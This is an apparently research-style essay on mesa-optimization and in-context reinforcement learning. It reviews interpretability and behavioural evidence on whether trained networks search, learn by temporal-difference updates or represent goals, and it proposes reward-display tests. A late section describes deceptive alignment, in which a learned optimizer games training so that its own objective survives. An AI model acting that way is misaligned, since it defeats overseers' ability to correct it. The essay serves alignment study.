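With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, a win moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.75. This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(r-V)^2$. If gradient descent on a network's weights is a search, it is hard to deny that this update is a very small search. But the update improves the accuracy of a prediction, and any search for reward comes afterwards, when the learner compares its estimates for A and B and picks the higher. One could therefore say that this learner optimizes twice, first for accuracy and then for reward, or that a subtraction and a comparison are too simple to count as optimization.

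Wang and colleagues fitted this update rule, which psychologists call the Rescorla-Wagner rule, to their network's choices between levers whose reward probabilities changed during an episode. The rule fitted better when its learning rate could differ between stable and volatile conditions. Allowing for occasional random choices improved the fit further, and they take this as a sign that the network doesn't use exactly this rule. Even a good fit would not have identified the mechanism, because other algorithms can produce similar choices.

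Premise 3 is therefore true of some learning algorithms and false of others, and the bandit experiments do not show which kind a network has. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 work on when learned search should appear, acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to judge a given model. It also gives tic-tac-toe as a task for which training does not need a mesa-optimizer, because simple rules play it perfectly, and the same is true of the two-lever task.

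### Whether anyone asked for an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between mesa-optimization and meta-optimization further complicates the conclusion. In meta-optimization, the task itself is optimization, such as tuning another system's gradient descent. This may well produce a learned optimizer, but its designers set out to find one. In mesa-optimization, the base optimizer searches for a model that does well at some task, and the model it finds optimizes because this helps with the task.

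Duan and colleagues designed RL²'s training to produce a learning algorithm, but the outer loop optimizes only the reward from playing and has no term for being a good optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat RL² and Wang and colleagues' network as attempts to use mesa-optimization for meta-learning.

In its discussion of related work, "Risks from Learned Optimization" cautiously reports what the two groups claim to have produced and says that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any at the time. An earlier footnote is more confident, citing Duan and colleagues' work as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Both passages rely on how the networks performed, but under the paper's own definition, performance cannot settle whether a network is an optimizer.

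Algorithm distillation is closer to meta-optimization because Laskin and colleagues set out to reproduce a learning algorithm, although the loss only measures how well the model predicts actions.

The distinction matters because Hubinger and colleagues worried both that optimization might appear where nobody intended it and that it might aim at the wrong thing. A learner that designers produced on purpose is weak evidence about the first worry. It can still be useful for studying the second, because designers can intend to produce a learner without determining what it will optimize for.

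### Behaviour that looks like planning

The best behavioural evidence for internal search comes from the two-step task, where Wang and colleagues' network made the choices a planner would make. They questioned whether it really planned, drawing on a study of how a player can make the same choices without planning.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated several kinds of player on a simplified two-step task. One player treated the previous trial as a cue. It learned separate action values for each combination of where it had landed and whether it had won, and settled into fixed responses such as "after a reward in state $a$, choose action A". Another estimated which state was currently better and had a fixed response for each case. Neither looked ahead, but both the standard analysis and a corrected version of it classified them as model-based. Both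 players also earned more than a simple model-free learner. A well-tuned simple learner won 59.4% of trials and a well-tuned planner 64.9%, so a learner could gain from finding such a habit.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a harder version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so these fixed responses stop working. This is a better test for an animal, but it would not be decisive for a network trained on many such swaps. The network could still choose without looking ahead, using a slightly more complex habit. It would keep one tally of whether action 1 currently tends to lead to state X and another of whether X is currently the better state, then take action 1 if both are true or both are false, and action 2 otherwise.

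Alver and Precup explain the model-based behaviour differently. They argue that a network has to model the current task's transitions and rewards to update its belief about that task. An explicit calculation with Bayes' rule does require such a model, but a trained network may update its beliefs another way. In the lever example, $d$ gives exactly the right beliefs, so the network needs no separate model of the levers' rewards.

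The more general problem is that good behaviour is what both hypotheses predict. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a trained network contains a search, and that a network would learn to play the levers well with probability 0.9 whether it contained one or not. Seeing it play well leaves the estimate at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

A network that explores a bandit's levers and then settles on one is not evidence of internal search. If "mesa-optimizer" is defined more loosely, as anything that adapts without weight updates, then any capable agent in a partly hidden world is one almost by definition, and the bandit results still add little to what we already knew.

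This argument is right about search, but it slightly understates what the experiments achieved. Training was not guaranteed to produce such policies, as the many failed runs on the image task showed. The argument also doesn't settle what larger systems do. If Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick are right that the prefrontal cortex is an inner learner, and if human planning takes place there, then at least one inner learner searches. That would be a reason to expect search in sufficiently capable networks, even if small ones rely on habits.

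### A rule that is enough for Dark Room

In algorithm distillation, the transformer improved on goals that it had not trained on. This seems to be stronger evidence of an inner optimizer, but in Dark Room a very simple rule is enough to produce the same improvement. The rule is to return to the location of any reward in the record, and to wander if there is none.

Dark Room's 81 tasks differ only in the location of the goal, so finding the goal once reveals everything that distinguishes one task from another. No cell is more than eight steps from the centre and an episode lasts 20 steps, so a player who has found the goal can reach it in every later episode by returning to the same cell. This rule involves no general method for weighing exploration against exploitation, and no planning beyond walking towards a known cell. It also fits the finding on context length, since a player can only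 return to a reward that is still in its context.

Dark Key-to-Door needs a slightly longer version of the rule, with two places to remember, and a player who has found both has nothing left to learn. The failure of models trained on 18 tasks or fewer does not count against the rule being simple, because a simple rule can still be hard for training to find, particularly when memorizing a few goals works just as well on the training data.

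Such a simple rule could be enough even though expert distillation failed to produce it. An expert reaches the goal in every episode, so its records contain no failures. On those records, "return to where the last reward came from" and "do what the last episode did" predict the same actions. A model that learned the second rule and went to the wrong place in one episode would go back there in the next. Given a record of half-competent play, it would continue at about that level, which is roughly what Laskin and colleagues observed. The records of a learning algorithm include episodes without reward, so they can teach a model to treat success and failure differently.

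This shows only that the rule is enough to explain the results, not that the transformer uses it. The rule also fits some experiments less well. In the three-dimensional maze, the agent has to recognise a place from images, which makes returning to it harder. In a bandit with uncertain payouts, one win doesn't identify the best lever, so a good player has to combine many results.

A sharper test would use a different kind of task from those in training. If a transformer trained only on Dark Room could learn from its context to collect keys and unlock boxes, that would be strong evidence of a fairly general inner learner. It would be less direct evidence of search, since a general learner might still work by updating estimates. Failing the test wouldn't rule out learning. Inner learners are specialised for their training tasks, so a successful one may use a narrow rule when those tasks are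 narrow.

The limited context is a reason to doubt that the method would scale to much harder tasks. A learner that sees only its last few episodes can remember where a goal was, but in a large environment with random outcomes it would have to estimate many probabilities from experience that keeps dropping out of its context.

### Five cases under different definitions

The strict 2019 definition leaves out many systems that reliably bring about an outcome. The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to this in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which divides optimization into two kinds. Selection compares candidates and keeps the one that scores best, as a search algorithm does. Control steers events as they unfold, as a thermostat does, and a controller need not represent its objective. Demski thinks both are worth calling optimization, and notes that the strict definition covers only selection.

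Demski's later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search such as planning. A mesa-controller is any model that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by search or by cruder means, including memorized responses. The essay also considers a third criterion, whether the system explicitly represents its objective. The three criteria give different results when applied to five cases.

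| Case | Searches through options (strict) | Steers towards an outcome (loose) | Represents what it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | No | Yes | Yes, as the temperature setting |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | No | Yes | No |
| The Dark Room rule | No | Yes | Yes, as a location taken from the record |
| A learner that updates value estimates | Arguably, when it compares the estimates | Yes | Yes, as the reward it expects from each option |
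| A tree search over possible actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the score it gives to each outcome |

The thermostat's "yes" in the loose column is uncertain. Richard Ngo pointed out that the loose definition includes any highly competent policy. In response, Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* requires that a mesa-controller not be totally short-sighted, but leaves open what that means. A thermostat reacts only to the present temperature, so it might not meet this requirement. The Dark Room rule more plausibly meets it, because the rule acts on a reward from an earlier episode.

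The value learner is hard to classify because search comes in degrees. Demski describes a range from brute-force search, through cleverer searches, methods such as calculus that find an answer directly, and decision trees, to plain lookup tables. With two levers, comparing two estimates is almost the same computation as checking the sign of a tally, so it makes little difference which one a network performs. The difference grows with the number of options. Twenty steps with five possible actions each make about 95 trillion sequences. A network could not store an evaluation of each one, so it would need either a compact rule or some way of generating and comparing candidates.

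### What depends on the choice

One argument for the loose definition is that equally effective mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are equally concerning because they have the same consequences. Demski adds that if controllers turn out to be less dangerous, that only makes them easier to guard against. The argument seems right about the harm a given system does, but it is less helpful for predicting what a system will do in an untested situation, where the mechanism matters.

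Suppose someone builds a wall across Dark Room between the start and the goal. A network that only steps towards a remembered location will push against the wall, while one that searches over routes and can recognise the wall will go around it, even though the two behave identically in the open room. If the remembered location were somewhere the designers didn't want the agent to go, the wall would stop only the first network. The strict definition picks out this kind of danger, in which a searcher can find new ways to reach the wrong goal, including ways that training never rewarded.

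Search isn't the only source of such flexibility, though. A system can also combine knowledge of its goal with knowledge of the world more directly, as one can with calculus for certain problems. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Mikulik, one of the co-authors, later recommended a post of his as a complement to the 2019 work, partly because it puts less emphasis on how the optimization happens (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*).

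If the loose definition makes every competent policy a mesa-optimizer, calling RL² one adds nothing to saying that it performs well. The distinction between locating and learning tasks is then more useful, at least for anyone whose safety case relies on a system lacking some ability. A general learner can acquire new abilities during use, while a system that can only locate tasks has roughly the abilities it gained in training, although designers may misjudge how far those extend.

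For questions about goals, the third criterion may be the most useful. Demski argues that there is little reason to expect a system with no explicit objective to be systematically misaligned. It might have picked up one bad habit, but there would be no particular reason for its other habits to push in the same direction. A represented objective can give many different actions a common direction. Inner learners complicate this, because the objective they represent may not come from training. The Dark Room rule, for example, steers towards a definite place, but it has no place to steer towards until the first reward arrives.

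## What algorithm runs inside the trained network

A search, an update rule and a fixed set of learned responses can all produce the same actions, so researchers have to look at a network's weights and activations to tell them apart. Much of this work has looked for temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning from experience how much reward to expect from a situation.

A situation's value is a forecast of the reward that will follow it. Finding values inside a network doesn't by itself show that the network aims at reward. A bookmaker can forecast how many goals a team will score without wanting it to score any. A forecast of reward becomes an aim only if the system uses it to choose between options, so how a network uses its values matters as much as whether it has them.

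### Temporal-difference learning

Let $V(s)$ be a learner's current estimate of the value of state $s$. After a move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the gap between the current estimate of the return from $s$ and a new estimate based on one observed reward and the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the update closes.

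For example, suppose a corridor has three places, Start, Middle and End. Moving from Start to Middle gives no reward, and moving from Middle to End gives a reward of 1 and finishes the episode. All estimates begin at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the first episode, the move out of Start changes nothing, because $V(\text{Middle})$ is still 0. The move out of Middle has an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, so $V(\text{Middle})$ rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from Start to Middle has an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, so $V(\text{Start})$ rises to 0.225. It rises even though the move gives no reward, because $V(\text{Middle})$ was already positive.

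The lever task has no next state, so the temporal-difference update reduces to the gradient-descent step $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$. With a next state, the update is no longer gradient descent, because the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains an estimate that changes along with the others, and the update is computed as if that estimate were fixed. The case for calling the update a very small search relied on its being gradient descent, so it is weaker here than for the levers.

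Q-learning applies the same rule to action values and assumes the agent will take the best available next action, so $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$.

### What attention layers can compute, and what training finds

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can carry out temporal difference updates in its activations, one per layer. The proof uses linear attention. Attention adds information to each item in a transformer's input from the other items, weighted by how well they match, and linear attention omits the usual normalization of those weights.

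The input has one column for each recorded move. A column contains a description of the state before the move, a discounted description of the state after it, and the reward. One further column describes the state whose value the network should estimate. If $\phi_j$ is the description of state $j$ and $w \cdot \phi_j$ its estimated value, each layer performs the update

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l\cdot\phi_{j+1} - w_l\cdot\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j.$$

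The bracket is the temporal-difference error of one recorded move, and the layer averages over all $n$ moves. $w$ exists only implicitly in the activations and starts at zero for each new context; it is not one of the network's weights. In the activations, the entry for a move's reward turns, layer by layer, into that move's current error, and the matching entry in the extra column turns into the value estimate with its sign reversed.

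With the two corridor moves as context, $1/n$ is 0.5 and acts as the learning rate. The first layer raises the estimated value of Middle to 0.5. The second raises Start to 0.225 and Middle to 0.75. If every state has its own separate description, each layer carries information about a reward back by one move, so a three-layer network of this kind cannot take into account a reward more than three moves ahead.

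All this shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. All the layers shared one set of weights, and every entry was free to change. The learned weights closely matched the construction, apart from a scaling factor. Training optimized only for good value estimates, and the same architecture can also represent a rival method, residual gradient, so neither guaranteed that training would arrive at temporal-difference learning. However, the outer loop was itself a temporal-difference algorithm, and other outer loops might lead to a different method.

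The tasks also had to differ in both their transition probabilities and their state descriptions. When either stayed the same, the inner algorithm did not appear, presumably because the weights could store what was constant.

The theory of training lags behind the experiments. For a single layer and under simplifying assumptions, Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that a certain set of weights is invariant, meaning that training never leaves the set once it enters. The set includes weights that implement the algorithm, but the proof does not show that training enters it. Their network estimates how much reward a given policy will collect, but it does not choose actions or have an objective.

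*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the approach to two algorithms that do improve a policy. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state. Its update target uses the action the player actually takes next, and the player usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic learning keeps preferences for actions separately from its value estimates, and strengthens the preference for an action when a positive error follows it. One layer of linear attention can perform a batch update for either algorithm.

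Liang and Lai train the network to reproduce the correct update, which a program calculates at every step, so the network has less to learn on its own. The loss is half the squared distance between that update and the network's output. They prove that this method converges, to their knowledge the first such proof for in-context reinforcement learning. The proof applies only if the weights start close enough to a set of solutions that perform the update exactly and the training tasks are varied enough. Then the loss falls exponentially and the weights converge to one of those solutions.

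In the experiments, the weights that matter started at small random values and the others at zero. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted weights was 1.000. On 100 new tasks, the network closely followed the teacher algorithm it had copied, improving from near-random to near-optimal play. It also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike those in training. The softmax versions that Liang and Lai tried performed worse than the teacher.

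So the weights of a trained network can implement a recognizable reinforcement-learning update, but the network is only one part of a learner. It receives the current estimates and some recent experience, and returns new estimates. Ordinary code then chooses actions, collects more experience and feeds it back. For actor-critic learning, the code also calculates beforehand how each action's probability responds to the preferences. Without this calculation, the network no longer recovered the exact update. The step most like a search, comparing options by their expected reward, takes place outside the network.

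These constructions mostly keep the full record of moves in the context. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of that record temporal-difference learning needs and designed a network that compresses it before running the updates. For 2,000 moves among 24 states, with 30 updates, the compressed context took 2.49 KiB, compared with 383 KiB in the format of Wang, Blaser and colleagues. The compression is like replacing a history of pulls with the tally $d$. This result, too, is mainly about what attention can represent. The paper's proof about training concerns an auxiliary objective and covers only the part of the network that runs the updates. Zhao and colleagues also cite recent constructions that extend temporal-difference updates to softmax attention, the kind used in standard transformers.

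### Error signals in a language model

The networks in these proofs are small, and their designers trained them for the purpose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for the same signals in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text.

Llama has 80 blocks of layers, and each block passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, so Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that encode these numbers as a few active features and then reconstruct the numbers from those features. This let them check whether any feature rose and fell with the temporal-difference error of a simulated learner.

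The first task was a deterministic version of the two-step task. The first choice leads to one of two states and earns no points, and the second choice earns points. Llama was prompted to get as many points as possible over 100 runs of 30 episodes each, and choices in the first seven episodes were random. The model often found the best policy, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. Q-learning fit the choices better than a learner that considers only immediate reward, with a misfit of 2,729 compared with 2,864.

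In block 34, one feature had a 0.58 correlation with the Q-learning model's error. The feature jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or transitions halfway through a run, as such an error should. When they set it to zero before each choice, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the block's most weakly correlated feature did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the first feature by −10 also made later activations track values and errors less closely.

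The correlation of 0.58 is modest evidence on its own, because it accounts for about a third of the variation and was the best match among a great many features. The interventions are more convincing, because choosing a feature for its correlation would not make it affect the model's play. They indicate that Llama's choices depend on something like surprise about reward. They don't show the step in which that surprise corrects a stored value, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit behind these signals is still unclear. The study covered one model, and each autoencoder works only for the task it was trained on.

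In the second task, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid from a record of their earlier moves. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Zeroing four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' errors made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing control features had very little effect. However, the values in this task belong to the agents being predicted, and a model would need them to predict those agents whether or not it was pursuing any goal of its own.

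The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 named nodes, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next node. Temporal-difference learning can handle this task by estimating how often the walk will visit each node in future instead of how much reward will follow. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this learner's errors, compared with 0.18 for the best match with simple surprise at the next node. Zeroing the strongest such feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest achievable accuracy is about 25%, because a node typically has four neighbours.

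The third task is the most informative about objectives. A signal with the form of a temporal-difference error appeared even though the task had no reward, so finding such a signal in a network is not evidence that the network pursues reward. Demircan and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning may simply help a model predict text. In the two-step task, Llama had value-like quantities that influenced its choices, but the prompt specified the goal.

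### A method outside the textbook

A researcher who looks for temporal-difference learning may miss an algorithm that nobody has named. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) instead worked backwards from a trained network to its method. The network was a three-layer decision-pretrained transformer that had learned to predict the best action from a record of exploration. Every new task gave the states new random codes, so the network could not recognize a place from training.

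One set of tasks used an open five-by-five grid. After a single encounter with the reward in its record, the network performed close to its best, and better than Q-learning trained on the same record. It took a shortcut in over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for a random policy, and these shortcuts often passed through states missing from the record. The other set used tree-shaped mazes, where the network also learned faster than Q-learning.

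Fang and Rajan then tested for signs of the two standard types of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner that relies on values should encode them in its activations. In the grid, a simple readout could recover values, but it worked better for values based on straight-line distance to the goal than for those based on the available moves. The apparent values therefore probably came from a map. In the tree mazes, the readout was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the whole route.

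A planner should need information about the states between its current position and the goal when it decides. The network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to the records of those states at decision time. The records near the current position and near the goal had the most influence.

In the grid, the network seems to place all the states on a flat map, work out the direction from the current state to the goal, and step that way. By the second layer, a readout could locate the current state to within about one cell and recover the angle to the goal. Blocking the second layer's access to records near the current state or the goal made the decisions worse.

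The trees call for a different algorithm. From any state, one move leads up towards the root and two lead down. The test maze had 127 states, and moving down was the best action in only six of them, all on the path from the root to the reward. While reading the record, the network appears to mark the moves on this path, starting from the reward and working outwards. At decision time it checks whether any marked move includes its current state. If one does, the network takes the downward move that it implies. Otherwise it goes up.

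Fang and Rajan conclude that neither method fits the usual division into model-free and model-based learning. Earlier suggestions that such networks plan were based on behaviour, and Fang and Rajan allow that planning might develop in other settings. Their evidence against planning concerns the moment of decision. A planner would mark the path at that moment, but the network marks it earlier and stores the result in its memory of the moves. Even this earlier step doesn't look like a search in the strict sense, because each state in a tree has only one parent, so there are no alternative paths to compare when following the path back from the reward. The method in the grid doesn't compare routes either, and a wall between the start and the goal would presumably make it fail.

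Of the in-context learners examined so far, the grid transformer comes closest to representing an aim explicitly. It represents where the goal is relative to its own position, and its choices depend on that information. It got the location from the record, as the Dark Room rule would. But the interventions only removed information about the goal. A more direct test would write a false location into the activations and check whether the network heads there. The result also comes from the best of five small networks, all trained on optimal actions with records they had not collected themselves. A network that has to explore for itself may work differently.

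### Comparison with the ideal Bayesian learner

For simple tasks, the ideal learner only has to keep the relevant counts. Mikulik and colleagues compared recurrent networks with this learner on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandits, each lasting 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal learner.

They also compared the internal states, using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation maps each state of the second to a state of the first, the states keep matching as new inputs arrive, and the two machines always give the same outputs. For the levers, a translation might take a network's activations and return $d$.

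Translating the networks' states into the ideal learner's states worked well, but translating in the other direction was not always accurate. The ideal learner's state does not depend on the order of coin tosses, while a network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because training does not reward discarding the order.

In the bandit tasks, however, even untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal learner's. A random recurrent network tends to reach a different state for every history, and a flexible translation can recover the counts from that state. This is why the match in outputs matters. More generally, recovering a quantity from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. For the features in Llama and the map in Fang and Rajan's transformer, that evidence comes from interventions.

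How closely a network resembles this ideal also depends on what its training rewards. The ideal learner maximizes average reward and is indifferent to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to the training procedure that produce agents sensitive to risk, or to situations where they lack knowledge. The match therefore comes from one common way of training and does not hold for inner learners in general.

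In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether decision-pretrained transformers do posterior sampling, which in bandits amounts to Thompson sampling. In theory they do, given a sufficiently expressive model and unlimited training data. Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

The first condition is that records with the same relevant totals must lead to the same action probabilities, whatever the order of the results. The second, the martingale property, is that a learner cannot expect its own probabilities to rise or fall on average, because if it could predict the direction of a change, it should already have adjusted them. For example, after one win on A, the probability that A is better is 0.8. If the player pulls A again, a win has a probability of 0.68 and would raise this figure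 to 0.94, while a loss has a probability of 0.32 and would lower it to 0.5. The average is $0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.5 \approx 0.8$, which equals the current probability.

To test the first condition, the researchers took records from 5,000 bandits and either sorted them by reward or replaced each reward with its lever's average plus a little noise. The decision-pretrained transformer violated the condition in every test. The largest p-value (the probability of a deviation at least this big arising by chance) was about 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-100}$. This transformer doesn't predict rewards, so they tested the second condition on two variants that do. One failed all the martingale tests, and the other failed all but two. In a further experiment, they removed the network's sensitivity to order. This guaranteed that it would pass the sorting test, but the other tests still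 showed violations.

These results are evidence against the exact claim, but they are less informative about how far the networks deviate from it. A p-value depends on both the number of samples and the size of the deviation, and 5,000 samples are enough to detect even a small deviation. In one type of bandit, a variant that failed the tests performed very nearly as well as Thompson sampling. The sorted records are also unusual inputs, since a player's rewards seldom arrive in ascending order. The order wouldn't affect a true posterior sampler, but it might affect a network trained on ordinary records.

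Chen and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Mikulik and colleagues, who measured how close networks come to the Bayesian ideal instead of testing whether they equal it, and also found that networks can retain the order of events. The Bayesian ideal can describe a trained network's behavior well while describing its internal computation less closely. A match with the ideal provides no evidence either way about a network's objectives, because Mikulik and colleagues found much the same match in networks that only predict coin tosses, which have no reward to pursue, as in networks that play bandits.

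### Search without learning from reward

The clearest evidence of search inside a trained network comes from a system that does not learn from reward in its context. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC that had learned the game through model-free training. They searched its activations for concepts useful in planning, traced how plans formed, and intervened on them to confirm that they affected the agent's behaviour. The agent's method strongly resembles a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at once, with many parts of the search running in parallel. During training, the agent began to form these plans as it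 began to benefit from extra computation before acting.

This evidence, which the two-step task could not provide, shows that model-free training can produce a network that plans. But the Sokoban player can see the whole puzzle from the start, so it doesn't need past rewards to find out which task it faces. In the lever task, the player has to learn from reward but has nothing to plan. Search and in-context reinforcement learning are therefore separate abilities, and finding one in a network doesn't show that it has the other.

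Experiments by Bush and colleagues show that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but representing a plan is different from representing an objective. An objective would be whatever makes the agent prefer one plan to another, such as a score for each plan or a record of where the boxes have to go. A search that works backwards from the goal must represent the goal in some form. But to show that this representation serves as the agent's objective, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the agent forms plans for the altered goal.

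## Reward read from the context or a goal built into the weights

Finding and rewriting a goal inside a network is hard. In-context learners are an easier place to start, because the reward, one likely source of their goals, is part of their input, and whoever runs the network can change that input.

Reward has two uses in meta-reinforcement learning. The outer loop scores the weights with it, and the network reads it from the record. Call the number that the outer loop scores the true reward, and the number that the network reads the displayed reward. In training they are always equal, so the training scores cannot reveal what the network would do if they came apart. It might pursue:

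- the base objective, internalized in the weights, whatever the display shows
- the displayed reward, whatever produces it
- a fixed goal for which the displayed reward is only evidence
- the aims of the algorithm it copies, if it learned by imitation

Wanting a number is different from using it as evidence. A driver who only wants the fuel gauge to point to "full" has a reason to glue the needle there, but this would not help a driver who wants to get home. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a system designed by hand to use reward as evidence. The system treats the reward function its designer supplies as a proxy that is reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind, and it proposes new environments to learn more about what the designer wants.

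Algorithm distillation complicates this distinction because it trains a transformer to imitate a source algorithm, with reward in the input but not in the loss. If the source algorithm explores for too long, the transformer is trained to do the same. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that such learners tend to copy the source's inefficiencies, including the slow policy changes that some algorithms impose on purpose. This doesn't prove that the transformer isn't pursuing reward, since it may not have learned a faster way to improve if its training data showed only slow improvement.

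### Internalization, modelling and pointing

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a mesa-optimizer can acquire information about the base objective. In internalization, the base optimizer adjusts the weights until the mesa-objective matches the base objective. In modelling, the mesa-optimizer incorporates the information into its model of the world, typically from its input, and its own objective may still differ from the base objective.

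A courier can likewise know an address by heart or read it off the parcel's label. Reading the label doesn't make the courier intend to go there. But if the courier's standing instruction is to deliver to whatever address is on the label, changing the label changes the destination. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-objective of this kind as one that "points to" the modelled information, and call the result corrigible alignment. The mesa-optimizer is corrigible (open to correction) only with respect to the base objective, which may not be what the programmers intended.

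Modelling the base objective can also lead to deceptive alignment, in which the mesa-optimizer has a different objective. It uses what it knows about the base objective to score well in training, so that training does not change its own objective.

Training might find a pointer because it takes less space to store than a complete objective, since the environment supplies the details. But a pointer slows down every run, because the network has to look those details up. Hubinger and colleagues' main reason for doubting that training would find one is that a pointer is useful only to a network that already has a model of the base objective to point to, and such a network might already have become deceptive. This argument is weaker for an in-context learner that sees its rewards, which needs no sophisticated model of the base objective because its input contains the score as a number.

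In the lever task, something like a pointer is almost unavoidable because the good lever changes from task to task. The win probabilities stored in the weights are knowledge about the task, not a goal, so what training puts in the weights is not necessarily part of the objective. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, using a prior over tasks as their example.

### The side-channel test

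Hubinger proposed a way to tell internalization from modelling in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). Researchers would train an agent by reinforcement learning with its previous reward in its observation. At test time, they would change the observed reward and measure how far the agent keeps optimizing the original reward and how far it switches to the new one. The agent should have a memory so it can track its return. Hubinger also wanted to compare it with an agent that never sees a reward and one that sees in advance the reward each action would give.

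In a comment under the proposal, he predicted the results for the two pure cases. An agent that has internalized the objective should either continue to do well on the old reward but do badly on the new one, or do badly on both. An agent that relies on modelling should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one, which he considered the interesting outcome.

His predictions don't cover the deceptive agent, which would also switch to the new reward if it believed the altered display showed what training currently rewards. The test therefore can't distinguish a pointer from deception.

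It also fails on the two-lever task. Suppose A is the good lever and someone inverts the display, so that every win appears as 0 and every loss as 1. Pulls of A now show a 1 20% of the time, and pulls of B show a 1 80% of the time. A learner that pursues the displayed reward settles on B. So does a learner whose goal is real wins and that uses the display to find them, and so does a faithful copy of any sensible bandit algorithm. Over four pulls with the best policy, each collects about 2.6 in displayed reward and 1.4 in true reward.

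This result would count as modelling by Hubinger's criteria, because the learner does badly on the old reward and well on the new one, but every learner that can play the levers would produce it. An inverted display when A is good generates the same records as an accurate display when B is good, so no learner could tell the two situations apart, whatever its goal. Because the displayed reward is the only clue to which lever is better, a useful test needs a task that provides another clue.

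### A maze with two clues

A version of the red-door maze can serve as an example. In training, doors always appear together with displayed reward, rather than with redness as in the original.

Each maze contains a door and a pillar, and the agent plays ten episodes in it. Reaching the door gives a true reward of 1 and reaching the pillar gives 0. The agent sees its last reward. In half of the training mazes it also sees both shapes, so it can walk straight to the door. In the other half, identical covers hide the shapes, so the agent has to try one object and use the displayed reward to work out which is the door. Training therefore teaches the network to use both shape and displayed reward, which always indicate the same object in these mazes.

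At test, the display shows 1 at the pillar and 0 at the door. Each record begins with one visit to each object, so the agent has seen the altered numbers before it chooses.

| What the learner pursues | Choice when it can see the shapes | Choice when covers hide the shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, ignoring the display | Door | Either, at chance |
| Displayed reward | Pillar | Pillar |
| Doors, with the display as evidence | Door | Pillar |
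| The aims of a copied algorithm | Whatever the source would do after the same record | Whatever the source would do after the same record |

A learner that ignored the display would do poorly in the covered mazes during training, so a successful network should rarely ignore it. The mazes with visible shapes distinguish the two more interesting cases, a learner that pursues the displayed reward and one that uses it as evidence.

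Detecting a copied aim requires a further test, in which the source algorithm could have a habit that lowers its return, such as visiting the left-hand object in every fifth episode. A network trained on return in the same mazes should lose the habit, while a network that faithfully copies the algorithm should keep it.

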